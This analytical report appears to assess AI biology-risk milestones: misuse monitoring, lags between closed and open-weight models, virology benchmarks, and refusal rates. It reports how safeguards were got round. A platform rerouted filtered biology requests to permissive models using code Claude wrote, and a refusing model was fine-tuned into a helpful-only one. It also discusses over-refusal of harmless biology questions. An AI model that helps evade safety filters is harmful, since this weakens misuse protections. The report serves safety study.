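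Zhang and colleagues found that in 2025, people without biology training could get expert-level answers to dual-use questions from commercial models, and few of them mentioned safeguards as an obstacle. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations. The study did not test whether the stricter products of late 2026 would stop someone asking for plainly dangerous help.

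### What monitoring has caught

Developers hold the only direct records of what their customers attempt, and until recently they had published almost nothing about biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the researchers meant harm.

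One case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to change the transmissibility and immune evasion of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The filter stopped every exchange connected with the application. Anthropic investigated anyway and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and set up the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

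In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the two models that did poorly on BioTIER. Anthropic judges that they gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have given. Here the safeguards lowered the quality of the help without ending it, which a simple pass-or-fail measure would not show.

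The other three cases mostly got past the filters because the filters were not built to stop them. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proposal focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. This research fell outside the purpose of Anthropic's filter, which is to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential. The company banned the accounts in both toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions.

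These cases are good evidence that monitoring can connect requests that look ordinary one at a time, but poor evidence of how much misuse it catches, because Anthropic chose the most notable examples and nobody can count the misuse that monitoring missed. Some customers use services that retain no data, which hides the content of their conversations. Anthropic also usually can't track what users do after they move to another company's model.

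The closest figure to a total is roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, found in a 30-day search of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions. The cases involve trained scientists, several with state support, whereas most milestones based on expert-level answers are meant to track help for novices. Anthropic does not read the cases as a sign that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

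It does conclude that, because intent is so hard to judge in technical work, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm." Anthropic argues that developers should offer advanced biology capabilities only through programs for trusted users. If they do, the choice of whose access to test will matter even more under the deployment rule.

Filters on biology also do little to stop other developers from copying a model's general ability. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning on a large scale and help train its Qwen models, some of which are open-weight. According to Anthropic's research, a model trained this way can gain dangerous capabilities in biology without Claude's safeguards, even if the copied exchanges contain little biology. Anthropic competes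 with Alibaba, so outside confirmation would be valuable. If the finding is right, even a well-guarded closed model can help open-weight models reach a milestone sooner.

### What a closed model's pass counts for

Under the capability rule, a pass with safeguards off is enough. GPT-5.5's 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test would meet a 50% milestone on the day of the test, even if the public product later refused such questions. A failure with safeguards on doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, because it may have been able to answer the questions it refused. GPT-5.4's 83.8% on OpenAI's troubleshooting test wouldn't be enough to meet an 80% milestone, because the score includes credit for questions the model never answered, so a helpful-only version would have to take the test.

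Under the deployment rule, GPT-5.5's 52.0% is only a candidate result, because OpenAI had turned off filters that customers would face. A pass with every safeguard on is stronger evidence because it meets both the deployment rule and the capability rule. A model that can give the answers with its filters on can also give them with the filters off.

Under the open-weight rule, forecasters use the date of a closed model's pass only to measure how many months later a downloadable model reaches the same score.

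## How the lag between closed and open-weight models is measured

General estimates of how far open-weight models are behind closed ones range from about three to ten months. The estimates cover different fields and tests, but much of the spread comes from the use of two definitions of "behind."

The frontier lag is the time since a closed model first outperformed today's best open-weight model. The crossing lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a fixed score and the first open-weight model reaching it. A milestone is a fixed score, so the crossing lag is the relevant measure, but the best-documented estimate, from the research organization Epoch AI, is of the frontier lag.

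### Epoch AI's index and daily comparison

Measuring a gap over several years requires a scale that works for both old and new models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models on one set of benchmarks, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era." Models fail nearly all of a test much newer than they are and pass nearly all of a much older one.

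Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fits one statistical model to all the results so that it can compare AI models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

For an estimate published in May 2026, Epoch went through every day from January 1 to May 28 and did the following:

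1. It found the open-weight model with the highest index score available on that day.
2. It looked back for the most recent date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. It counted the days since that date.

The average of those daily counts is the lag.

The second step depends on what "significantly better" means, since index scores are uncertain. Epoch uses a bootstrap, drawing new datasets at random from its real benchmark results, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the index to each dataset and compares the open-weight model's score with the older leader's. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the datasets, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up.

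This rule favors open-weight models. If Epoch drew 1,000 datasets and an open-weight model beat a closed model in only 60 of them, Epoch would still count the open-weight model as level, even though the closed model looked better in the other 940.

On this measure, open-weight models were four months behind on average, or six months if the open-weight model's main score must be strictly higher than that of the model it is catching up to. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Converting points into time at that pace would therefore give a lag about twice the four-month average.

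Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the two-month effect of the 5% rule.

Epoch thinks its estimate may understate the true gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

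### Why a milestone needs the crossing lag

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows how far apart the two lags can be. These are its scores and those of two closed models in Epoch's May table:

| Model | Access | Released | Index score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 7, 2025 | 150.00 | 146.38 to 157.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 | 150.79 to 161.36 |
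| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | April 20, 2026 | 151.60 | 148.44 to 159.28 |

Going by the main scores, K2.6 beat every closed model released before Gemini 3 Pro. This means the best closed model was last no better than K2.6 in mid-November 2025, so the frontier lag was about five months when K2.6 came out. The crossing lag for a milestone score of 150 is more than eight months, because GPT-5 reached that score on August 7, 2025, and K2.6 became the first open-weight model to reach it 256 days later.

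The two lags differ because new models raise the frontiers in jumps. If both frontiers rose smoothly, the lags would be equal. The best closed score hardly rose for more than three months after GPT-5, and K2.6 then scored slightly above that level. Those months count toward the crossing lag but not the frontier lag.

When an open-weight model first reaches a milestone, the crossing lag can never be shorter than that day's frontier lag, provided both use the main scores. Any closed model that beats the open-weight one has also passed the milestone, so it can't have come out before the first closed model to pass. Earlier crossings in Epoch's table fit this pattern:

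| Milestone | First closed model | First open-weight model | Crossing lag | Frontier lag that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | 1.1 months |
| 140 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 145 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 4.0 months | 3.3 months |
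| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 months | 5.0 months |

A forecaster who used the wrong lag for the last of these would have predicted it five and a half months too early. In October 2025, Epoch's published average was three months, and adding that to GPT-5's release date gives November 7, 2025. Moonshot released a new open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the day before, but it scored only 145.60.

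The crossing lag also depends heavily on where the milestone is set. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.86 in January 2025, 0.14 points short of the 140 milestone. If the milestone had been 139.8, the crossing lag would have been 34 days instead of 162.

The lag is often longer for milestones such as "an open-weight model matches o3" than for round-number scores, because the open-weight model has to reach the closed model's full score, which may be well above the last round number it passed. No open-weight model matched o3's 147.27 until Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, more than nine months after o3. Matching the original o1 took about seven months. One exception is the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 145.07, barely above the threshold in the table. An open-weight model passed it in four months.

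All of these dates are uncertain. The intervals for GPT-5 and K2.6 overlap for most of their length, so K2.6's 1.6-point lead could easily be noise. A stricter criterion might require the bottom of the interval to reach 150. Gemini 3 Pro would then be the first closed model to pass, in November 2025, and no open-weight model in the table would have passed by late May 2026, more than six months later.

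Index scores also change when Epoch adds results and refits the model. In Epoch's October 2025 table, o3 scored 144.16 at its high reasoning setting, and by May 2026 its score was 147.27. The first version of Kimi K2 rose from 134.84 to 140.60. Some of this may come from a change in how Epoch combines results from different settings, but a question on whether o3 had reached 145 would have resolved differently in the two tables. A milestone based on a composite index should therefore specify which edition counts. A single test with a fixed set of questions avoids this problem.

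### The US government's estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, reports longer lags than Epoch does. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI also combines benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

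pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the observed results, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

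DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

CAISI and Epoch disagree less than they appear to, even though CAISI's figure of eight months is about twice Epoch's. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and counted the time since GPT-5 came out. That is close to a crossing lag at GPT-5's level, which Epoch's table lists as 8.4 months. Epoch's 8.4 months is for a different open-weight model (V4 Pro had no index score in its table), but the two models came out four days apart.

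CAISI's trend lines also compare the best American models with the best Chinese ones, rather than closed models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons are similar because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But if an American model became the strongest open-weight model, the open-weight lag would shrink while the Chinese lag stayed the same.

The next estimate was shorter. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an open-weight model released in June performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which had come out the previous December. That puts it about six months behind. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but its position depended greatly on the test:

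| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science) | Public | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Not public | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

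GLM-5.2 appeared to have caught up with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but was far behind on PortBench. Part of the contrast comes from the difficulty of the tests, since every model scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which left little room for a gap to show. The three mathematics tests in the same assessment left even less room, with every model at 95% or more.

To make the comparison fairer, CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developer's published results to rule out setup errors. It also tested the closed models with their service-level safeguards off, although every model kept its trained refusals. Small choices still affected the scores. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that its developer had recommended.

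### Public and private benchmarks

DeepSeek's own results show V4 Pro performing as well as closed models that were only about two months old. CAISI measured a lag of eight months, partly because it included tests that DeepSeek did not report, two of which have questions that are not public. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not choose the ones that made the model look worse.

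In 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on eight private benchmarks, but only 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. These figures are crossing lags. For most benchmarks, the analysts set a threshold at every 5 percentage points and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed it to when the first open-weight model did. Together, the benchmarks supplied about 110 usable crossings.

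The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily for public tests, or fail to keep all the test questions out of their training data. But the private and public benchmarks also cover different skills. For example, all three tests classed as reasoning were private, and reasoning showed the largest gap of any category.

Some of the gap on private tests may come from the testing itself. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run its model through another company. That company's setup may be slightly faulty, which would make the model look worse than it is. Closed models can also have an unfair advantage on private tests. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and questions from the ARC-AGI reasoning tests pass through developers' services whenever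 someone tests a closed model. Both problems would make the gap look larger. Even so, the lag on both private and public tests was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and then grew.

Any average of crossing lags also leaves out the crossings that haven't happened yet, which can include the longest lags. If closed models reached a score a year ago and open-weight models still haven't, that lag is already a year long but isn't counted in the average. Forecasts of when an open-weight model will match the newest closed one should therefore allow for a longer wait than the average of past lags.

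The first thing to check for a biology milestone is whether developers could have trained on its questions. If they could, an open-weight model may reach the score months before it can give equally good help with unfamiliar problems. The milestone would then resolve before the risk it is meant to indicate has arrived, even though the score was genuine.

### What shortens and lengthens the lag

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can shorten the lag. A company that can collect answers from a rival's closed model can skip some of the work of discovering how to produce them. DeepSeek has openly used distillation with its own models, and in January 2025 it released smaller models trained on R1's answers.

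Distillation, which trains a new model on a closed model's answers, can only begin once outsiders have access to the closed model. It also works unevenly, because the new model learns most about whatever those answers cover. In July 2026, a joint assessment by the British and American testing institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well below the newest closed models on cybersecurity, although it had done very well on general rankings. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That is plausible, but putting less effort into cybersecurity would produce the same result.

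Because of distillation, past lags between closed and open-weight models may not predict the lag for a future milestone. Anthropic's research suggests that filters on biology may do little to slow a rival, but if a closed developer keeps the whole model private, the rival can't copy any of it until the model is released.

Training toward benchmarks shortens the measured lag more than the real one. In the most obvious case, the model has memorized the answers. More often, a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble the test, which improves it mainly on that type of task. Closed developers do this too, but if Epoch is right that open-weight developers do it more aggressively, the lag measured on public tests will be smaller than the real one.

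Leaving out unreleased closed models makes the lag look shorter than it is. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but didn't release it until April 16, 2025. Open-weight models matched o3's index score a little over nine months after its release, or about thirteen months after the announcement. The thirteen-month figure is right only if the model OpenAI tested in December was as good as the one it later released, which may not be true.

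The lag is measured from the closed model's first credible test result under the capability rule, or from the date the public gets access to it under the deployment rule. This choice can change the measured lag by months, even when the open-weight model's date stays the same.

The calculation leaves out models that don't have enough public benchmark results to get an index score. Epoch's May table, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Open-weight models can also lack scores, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the first open-weight model to reach a milestone goes untested, the measured lag will be too long.

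The lag also varies by field. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The paper warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index built for cybersecurity.

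### Estimates from the second half of 2026

Kimi K3 made earlier general estimates of the lag look out of date. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and AI executives had been taking comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. In July, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website users see). Both were among the newest closed models, so the frontier lag was zero on that test alone.

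Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights on July 27. Under the open-weight rule, only the second date counts. Eleven days make little difference to a lag of several months, but a developer could wait much longer to publish the weights, or never publish them.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the general gap on Epoch's index was five points on September 1, down from an average of eight earlier in the year. A figure for one day can mislead because the gap changes with each release. In Epoch's May table, the best closed model was 6.0 points ahead when Kimi K2.5 came out in late January. The lead was 9.5 points by early March, after several closed releases. K2.6 cut it to 6.1 in April, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to 7.8.

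Mozilla also estimated the lag from data collected by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, and the usual measure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. This implies that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

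In the same fit, open-weight models improve faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates held, the gap would disappear in less than a year. This projection is uncertain because small errors in either rate would change the date a lot, and the benchmark comparison from earlier in 2026 found the gap growing.

Estimates from the autumn still depend on the task. Epoch AI's topic page, *Open-weight models*, includes a September test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones. On December 3, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models with earlier scores from closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

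Raschka's estimate of 93 days is the shortest of these recent general ones, but it describes one strong model, and the next milestone may fall just above that model's score. Epoch's table supports a first guess that an open-weight model will reach a fixed score on a general test four to nine months after a closed model does. A forecaster should lean toward the longer end if the questions are private, or if the milestone is set at the exact score of a new closed model.

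## How far open-weight models trail on biology tasks

A first guess for general tests is that open-weight models take four to nine months to match closed models' scores. That is a reasonable starting point for biology too, but the evidence on biology is too imprecise to narrow the range. In the most direct comparison, one leading open-weight model was "a few months" behind closed models. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), open-weight models probably took between 4 and 14 months to reach o3's score. Specialized biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, often have no lag because their developers publish the weights from the start.

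### SecureBio's dashboard and index

Scores from different testers are hard to compare because prompts, reasoning settings and the handling of refusals can each change a result by several points. SecureBio reduces this problem by running every model on its public dashboard through the same pipeline with identical settings. The results cover models from nine AI companies and span more than three years. The tests range from question-and-answer tests such as the VCT to agent tests, in which a model uses software to complete a multi-step task.

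SecureBio also combines the scores into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. The method doesn't require every model to take the same tests, so a model that cannot read images could still be included based on its text-only results. An index is also harder to inflate by training for a single test.

A newer model can improve on some biology tests and do worse on others. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and slightly higher on questions about especially worrying pathogens. But it did worse on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory methods, and on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 questions that only a handful of leading specialists could answer. An open-weight model could therefore match the newest closed model on one biology test and remain far behind older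 closed models on another.

Refusals also make the scores harder to compare. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio recorded 53.2% for the pre-release GPT-5.5 and 63.2% for the older GPT-5.2 Pro, excluding refused questions. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the test. If those refusals counted as wrong, its score would drop to about 53%, and most or all of its lead would disappear. A milestone based on the index would need to specify which edition counts and how refusals are scored.

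### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

The safety nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, with closed models on cybersecurity and biology. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays TechCrunch's coverage. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

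"A few months behind GPT-5.5" probably means that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from a few months earlier, which makes the figure a frontier lag. It cannot mean that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.5 a few months after GPT-5.5 came out, because GPT-5.5 was less than two months old when Z.AI released GLM-5.2. The crossing lag at GLM-5.2's level could be longer, as it was for Kimi K2.6.

Government testers at CAISI found lags in a similar range but gave no separate figure for biology. They estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall, but on cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. SaferAI described cyber and biology together, which could hide a similar difference between the two fields.

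The contrast in refusals is also narrower than it seems. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often on the cyber benchmark that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it. That result doesn't show how the model would have handled the biology tasks, though its successor, Opus 4.8, refused about 95% of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER.

### Crossing lags on the virology test

The closed side of the comparison is fairly well documented:

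| Closed model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

The best score by a closed model rose by about 8 points in the first year and another 9 in the following seven months. At those rates, a four-month lag behind the frontier equals only three to five points. Testers therefore have to measure open and closed models the same way, because a different reasoning setting could create or erase a gap of that size.

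The experts' average of 22.1% and o3's 43.8% are fixed levels that make natural milestones. But SecureBio's latest chart puts the expert baseline at 21.6%, so a question that says only "the expert average" could mean either 22.1% or 21.6%.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert on the VCT, so a closed model probably passed the expert average of 22.1% at about that time. It is less certain when an open-weight model did so. By August 2025, closed models were well above that average, and gpt-oss-120b had nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on the company's own troubleshooting test. An open-weight model had therefore probably reached expert level on comparable text questions by then, which gives a lag of at most about 18 months. The lag may have been much shorter, since an earlier open-weight model could have reached that level.

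Closed models reached 43.8% on April 16, 2025, when OpenAI released o3. Almost four months later, gpt-oss-120b narrowly missed that score, which suggests that open-weight models had not quite reached it. If GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed frontier in virology, as it was on SaferAI's biology tasks, it should have scored above 43.8%. Open-weight models would then have reached that score by June 16, 2026, 14 months after o3's release.

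| VCT score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Likely crossing lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.1% (expert average) | Around February 2024 | By August 2025 | Up to about 18 months |
| 43.8% (o3) | April 2025 | Between August 2025 and June 2026 | About 4 to 14 months |

Both ranges use evidence from other tests, so they are estimates rather than hard limits. Open-weight models took nine months to match o3 on Epoch's general index, which suggests the middle of the second range. The virology date could have been earlier or later for the reasons below.

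Newer test results can tighten only the upper end of the range. For its Beam model, Reflection AI ran the virology test on other open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three came out at least a year after o3. If one of them scores above 43.8%, open-weight models had crossed that mark by its release date, but an older one may have crossed it first. Finding the actual date would require testing the strongest open-weight models of late 2025 under the same conditions as o3. This is possible because their weights are still available, whereas closed models often can't be retested because developers retire them.

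### Images can make the lag look longer

About two-thirds of the VCT's questions include an image, and some open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b, read only text. A text-only model that got every text question right and every image question wrong would score 31.4% (101/322). It would beat the average expert but score below o3, even if it knew more virology than o3 does.

A text-only model that matched o3 on the text questions might get 43.8% of them right. It would then score 13.7% on the whole test, well below the experts' 22.1%. To match the experts, it would have to get about 70% of the text questions right. Open-weight models could therefore miss a milestone on the full test for months because they couldn't process images, even though they were already giving expert-level written advice.

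Whether that matters for risk depends on the user. Someone troubleshooting an experiment may want to show the model a photograph of a gel or a cell culture, but describing it in words or using a second model that reads images would recover some of the lost performance.

The usual remedy is to score all models on the 101 text-only questions. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* does this in its comparison of 27 models on eight benchmarks. It reports that the top score on these questions rose more than fourfold over about three years, and that o3 performed twice as well as virology experts. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also leaves out image tasks. It uses the virology test, among others, to compare Meta's open-weight coding model with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

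A shorter test gives a less precise score. If the 101 questions were a random sample of possible virology problems, a score near 44% would have a margin of error of about ±10 points, compared with about ±5 for the full 322. SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 is much smaller because it reflects repeated runs on the same questions. That margin is appropriate for deciding whether a model passed this particular test, but it is far too small for deciding whether one model would be more useful than another on new problems.

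Meta warns that its intervals mix these two kinds of uncertainty. It also had to clean up answers from Llama 4 Maverick and its own model, because both sometimes formatted multiple-choice responses incorrectly. Without that step, part of the measured gap would have reflected differences in following instructions. Meta did not train any of the models further to bring out dangerous abilities, so its results may understate what a determined user could get from them.

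Meta's main finding was that its model performed at or below the level of the other three open-weight models on chemistry and biology. Meta concluded from this that releasing the model would add little risk to what was already available. The comparison included only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how far they trail closed ones.

### Filtered training data and refusals

Developers may also deliberately limit an open-weight model's biology abilities, for example by filtering hazardous material out of its training data. Some developers cite this filtering as a justification for publishing the weights. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), earlier work on language models suggests that filtering can weaken a model in one field while leaving its other abilities largely intact. A filtered model could therefore match a closed one on Epoch's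 general index and still be many months behind on dangerous biology.

Filtering by one company wouldn't necessarily lengthen the lag, though. The open-weight date depends on the first downloadable model to pass, so a single capable developer that doesn't filter can meet the milestone. The lag grows only if all the developers near the front filter, or if the one furthest ahead does.

Refusals can make the measured lag look smaller than it is. If testers count them as wrong answers, an open-weight model that answers everything can appear to catch up with a closed one without knowing any more. Most of the closed models' VCT scores don't have this problem, because SecureBio either saw no refusals or removed them. The distortion could be large on tests closer to actual misuse, where the better closed models may refuse most questions.

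Refusals can also put an open-weight model ahead in practice. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026) described a comparison of models on one research question, about a method of removing human DNA from patient samples so that laboratories can identify the microbes in them. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote the question and graded the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents and took less than four minutes.

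One question scored by one grader isn't enough to rank the models. Kimi K3 dropped from 85% to 75% at a lower reasoning setting, a change as large as the gap between the open-weight models and Opus 5. The refusal matters more, because a user who wanted this harmless answer could get it from a downloadable model but not from one of the strongest closed ones, so under the deployment rule the lag on that question was negative.

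Such refusals vary as providers change their services. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which began SecureBio's regular publication of refusal measurements on its dashboard, shows that the share of harmless biology prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57% in early November. A lag measured through commercial products can therefore change even when the biology knowledge in open-weight and closed models stays the same.

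### Specialized tools are often open from the start

AI for biology includes specialized tools as well as chatbots. These tools learn mainly from data such as DNA and protein sequences, and produce new sequences, predicted structures or estimates of how a mutation will affect a protein. AISI notes that their developers typically publish the weights. The tools are also smaller than leading language models, which makes them easier to train, share and alter.

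According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the best-performing tools with high potential for misuse were fully open, and only 3% of the 375 tools in a broader survey had any safeguard. These percentages describe different groups, so the 3% figure doesn't show how many of the tools in the first group had safeguards. The 61.5% figure may also rest on very few cases, since 8 out of 13 tools would give that share. The "high potential for misuse" category reflects reviewers' judgment rather than recorded harm.

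Even with those cautions, the pattern differs sharply from that of chatbots. If the first tool to reach a level of performance is downloadable, the capability rule and the open-weight rule give the same date, and governments get none of the advance notice they would have had if a closed model had reached that level first.

Measuring a lag across the remaining closed tools would be difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes a catalog of more than 360 biological models, with their developers, intended tasks, training data and estimated computing power. The catalog is useful for seeing who is building what, but a tool that predicts protein structures and one that generates DNA can't be scored on the same test. Each task would need its own milestone and its own dates for when closed and open-weight models reached it.

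Openness may also decline. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) finds that open-source biological AI remains active but that parts of the field are becoming less open. A US executive order from November 2025 calls for strict control of the data that outside collaborators can use in a federal program, and NTI suggests that even government-sponsored work may not be open. It adds that Alibaba may be moving from open models to closed ones for commercial reasons. That would affect chatbots too, because Alibaba's Qwen models have been among the strongest with public weights. Estimating a crossing lag assumes that somebody will eventually publish a good enough model, and the lag could grow if the leading open developers stop releasing weights.

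### What a chatbot-only milestone misses

A milestone that mentions only large language models would not register a new protein-design tool, however capable or easy to download. The VCT would not register it either, because a tool that outputs sequences can't answer questions about a failed experiment. The part of the work that chatbots do poorly could therefore become much easier while a forecaster saw no change in the milestone.

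Not everyone can use a tool once it is released, because many of these programs require users to prepare data, choose settings and recognize a bad result. Language models can increasingly do that work. SecureBio tests this with nine tasks, in which an agent plans a protein-design project, finds and prepares a structure, runs specialized tools such as ProteinMPNN and judges the output. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models when it didn't refuse, but it refused so often on most of the tasks that SecureBio could draw few firm conclusions.

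Knowing which tool to use seems easier than using it. *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter on AI and biology, describes an evaluation in which many models picked the right tool about 80% of the time when asked directly, but did worse when making the same choice in a realistic workflow. When agents failed to operate the tools, they had usually mishandled data or failed at a step they had to take on their own. Extra biological detail did not reliably help.

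If that result holds more widely, open-weight models' lag in operating biological tools is closer to their lag in general agent work than to their lag on a virology exam. They have recently looked weaker on some private tests of long software tasks than on public science questions, so they may take longer to become good at operating these tools than at giving advice.

Closed language models may also weaken the protection of keeping a biological tool private. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. The helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, and the rebuilt tool sometimes outperformed the published baseline. Once an open-weight agent can do the same, withholding a tool's weights while publishing a detailed paper will delay access by less than the developer intended.

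A milestone for the combined danger would therefore have to cover the language model, the biological tools it operates and the software that connects them. Under the open-weight rule, every part would have to be downloadable. Many of the tools already are, so the date the milestone is met would usually depend on the language model. Under the capability rule, a closed agent running an open tool would be enough, even though its developer's safeguards would still restrict what most users could do with it.

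## How well safeguards in open-weight models survive fine-tuning

An open-weight model's published score may describe a version that a malicious user wouldn't use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the version trained to refuse scored zero because it declined to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply with dangerous requests and to do better at biology. That copy scored higher than the human experts on the same questions.

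A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much further training or editing it survives. Researchers usually count this in steps or tokens. A step is one small update to the model's weights based on a batch of examples. A token is a word or part of a word.

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, unlearning is meant to remove it afterward, and filtering the training data is meant to keep it out from the start.

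### Trained refusals

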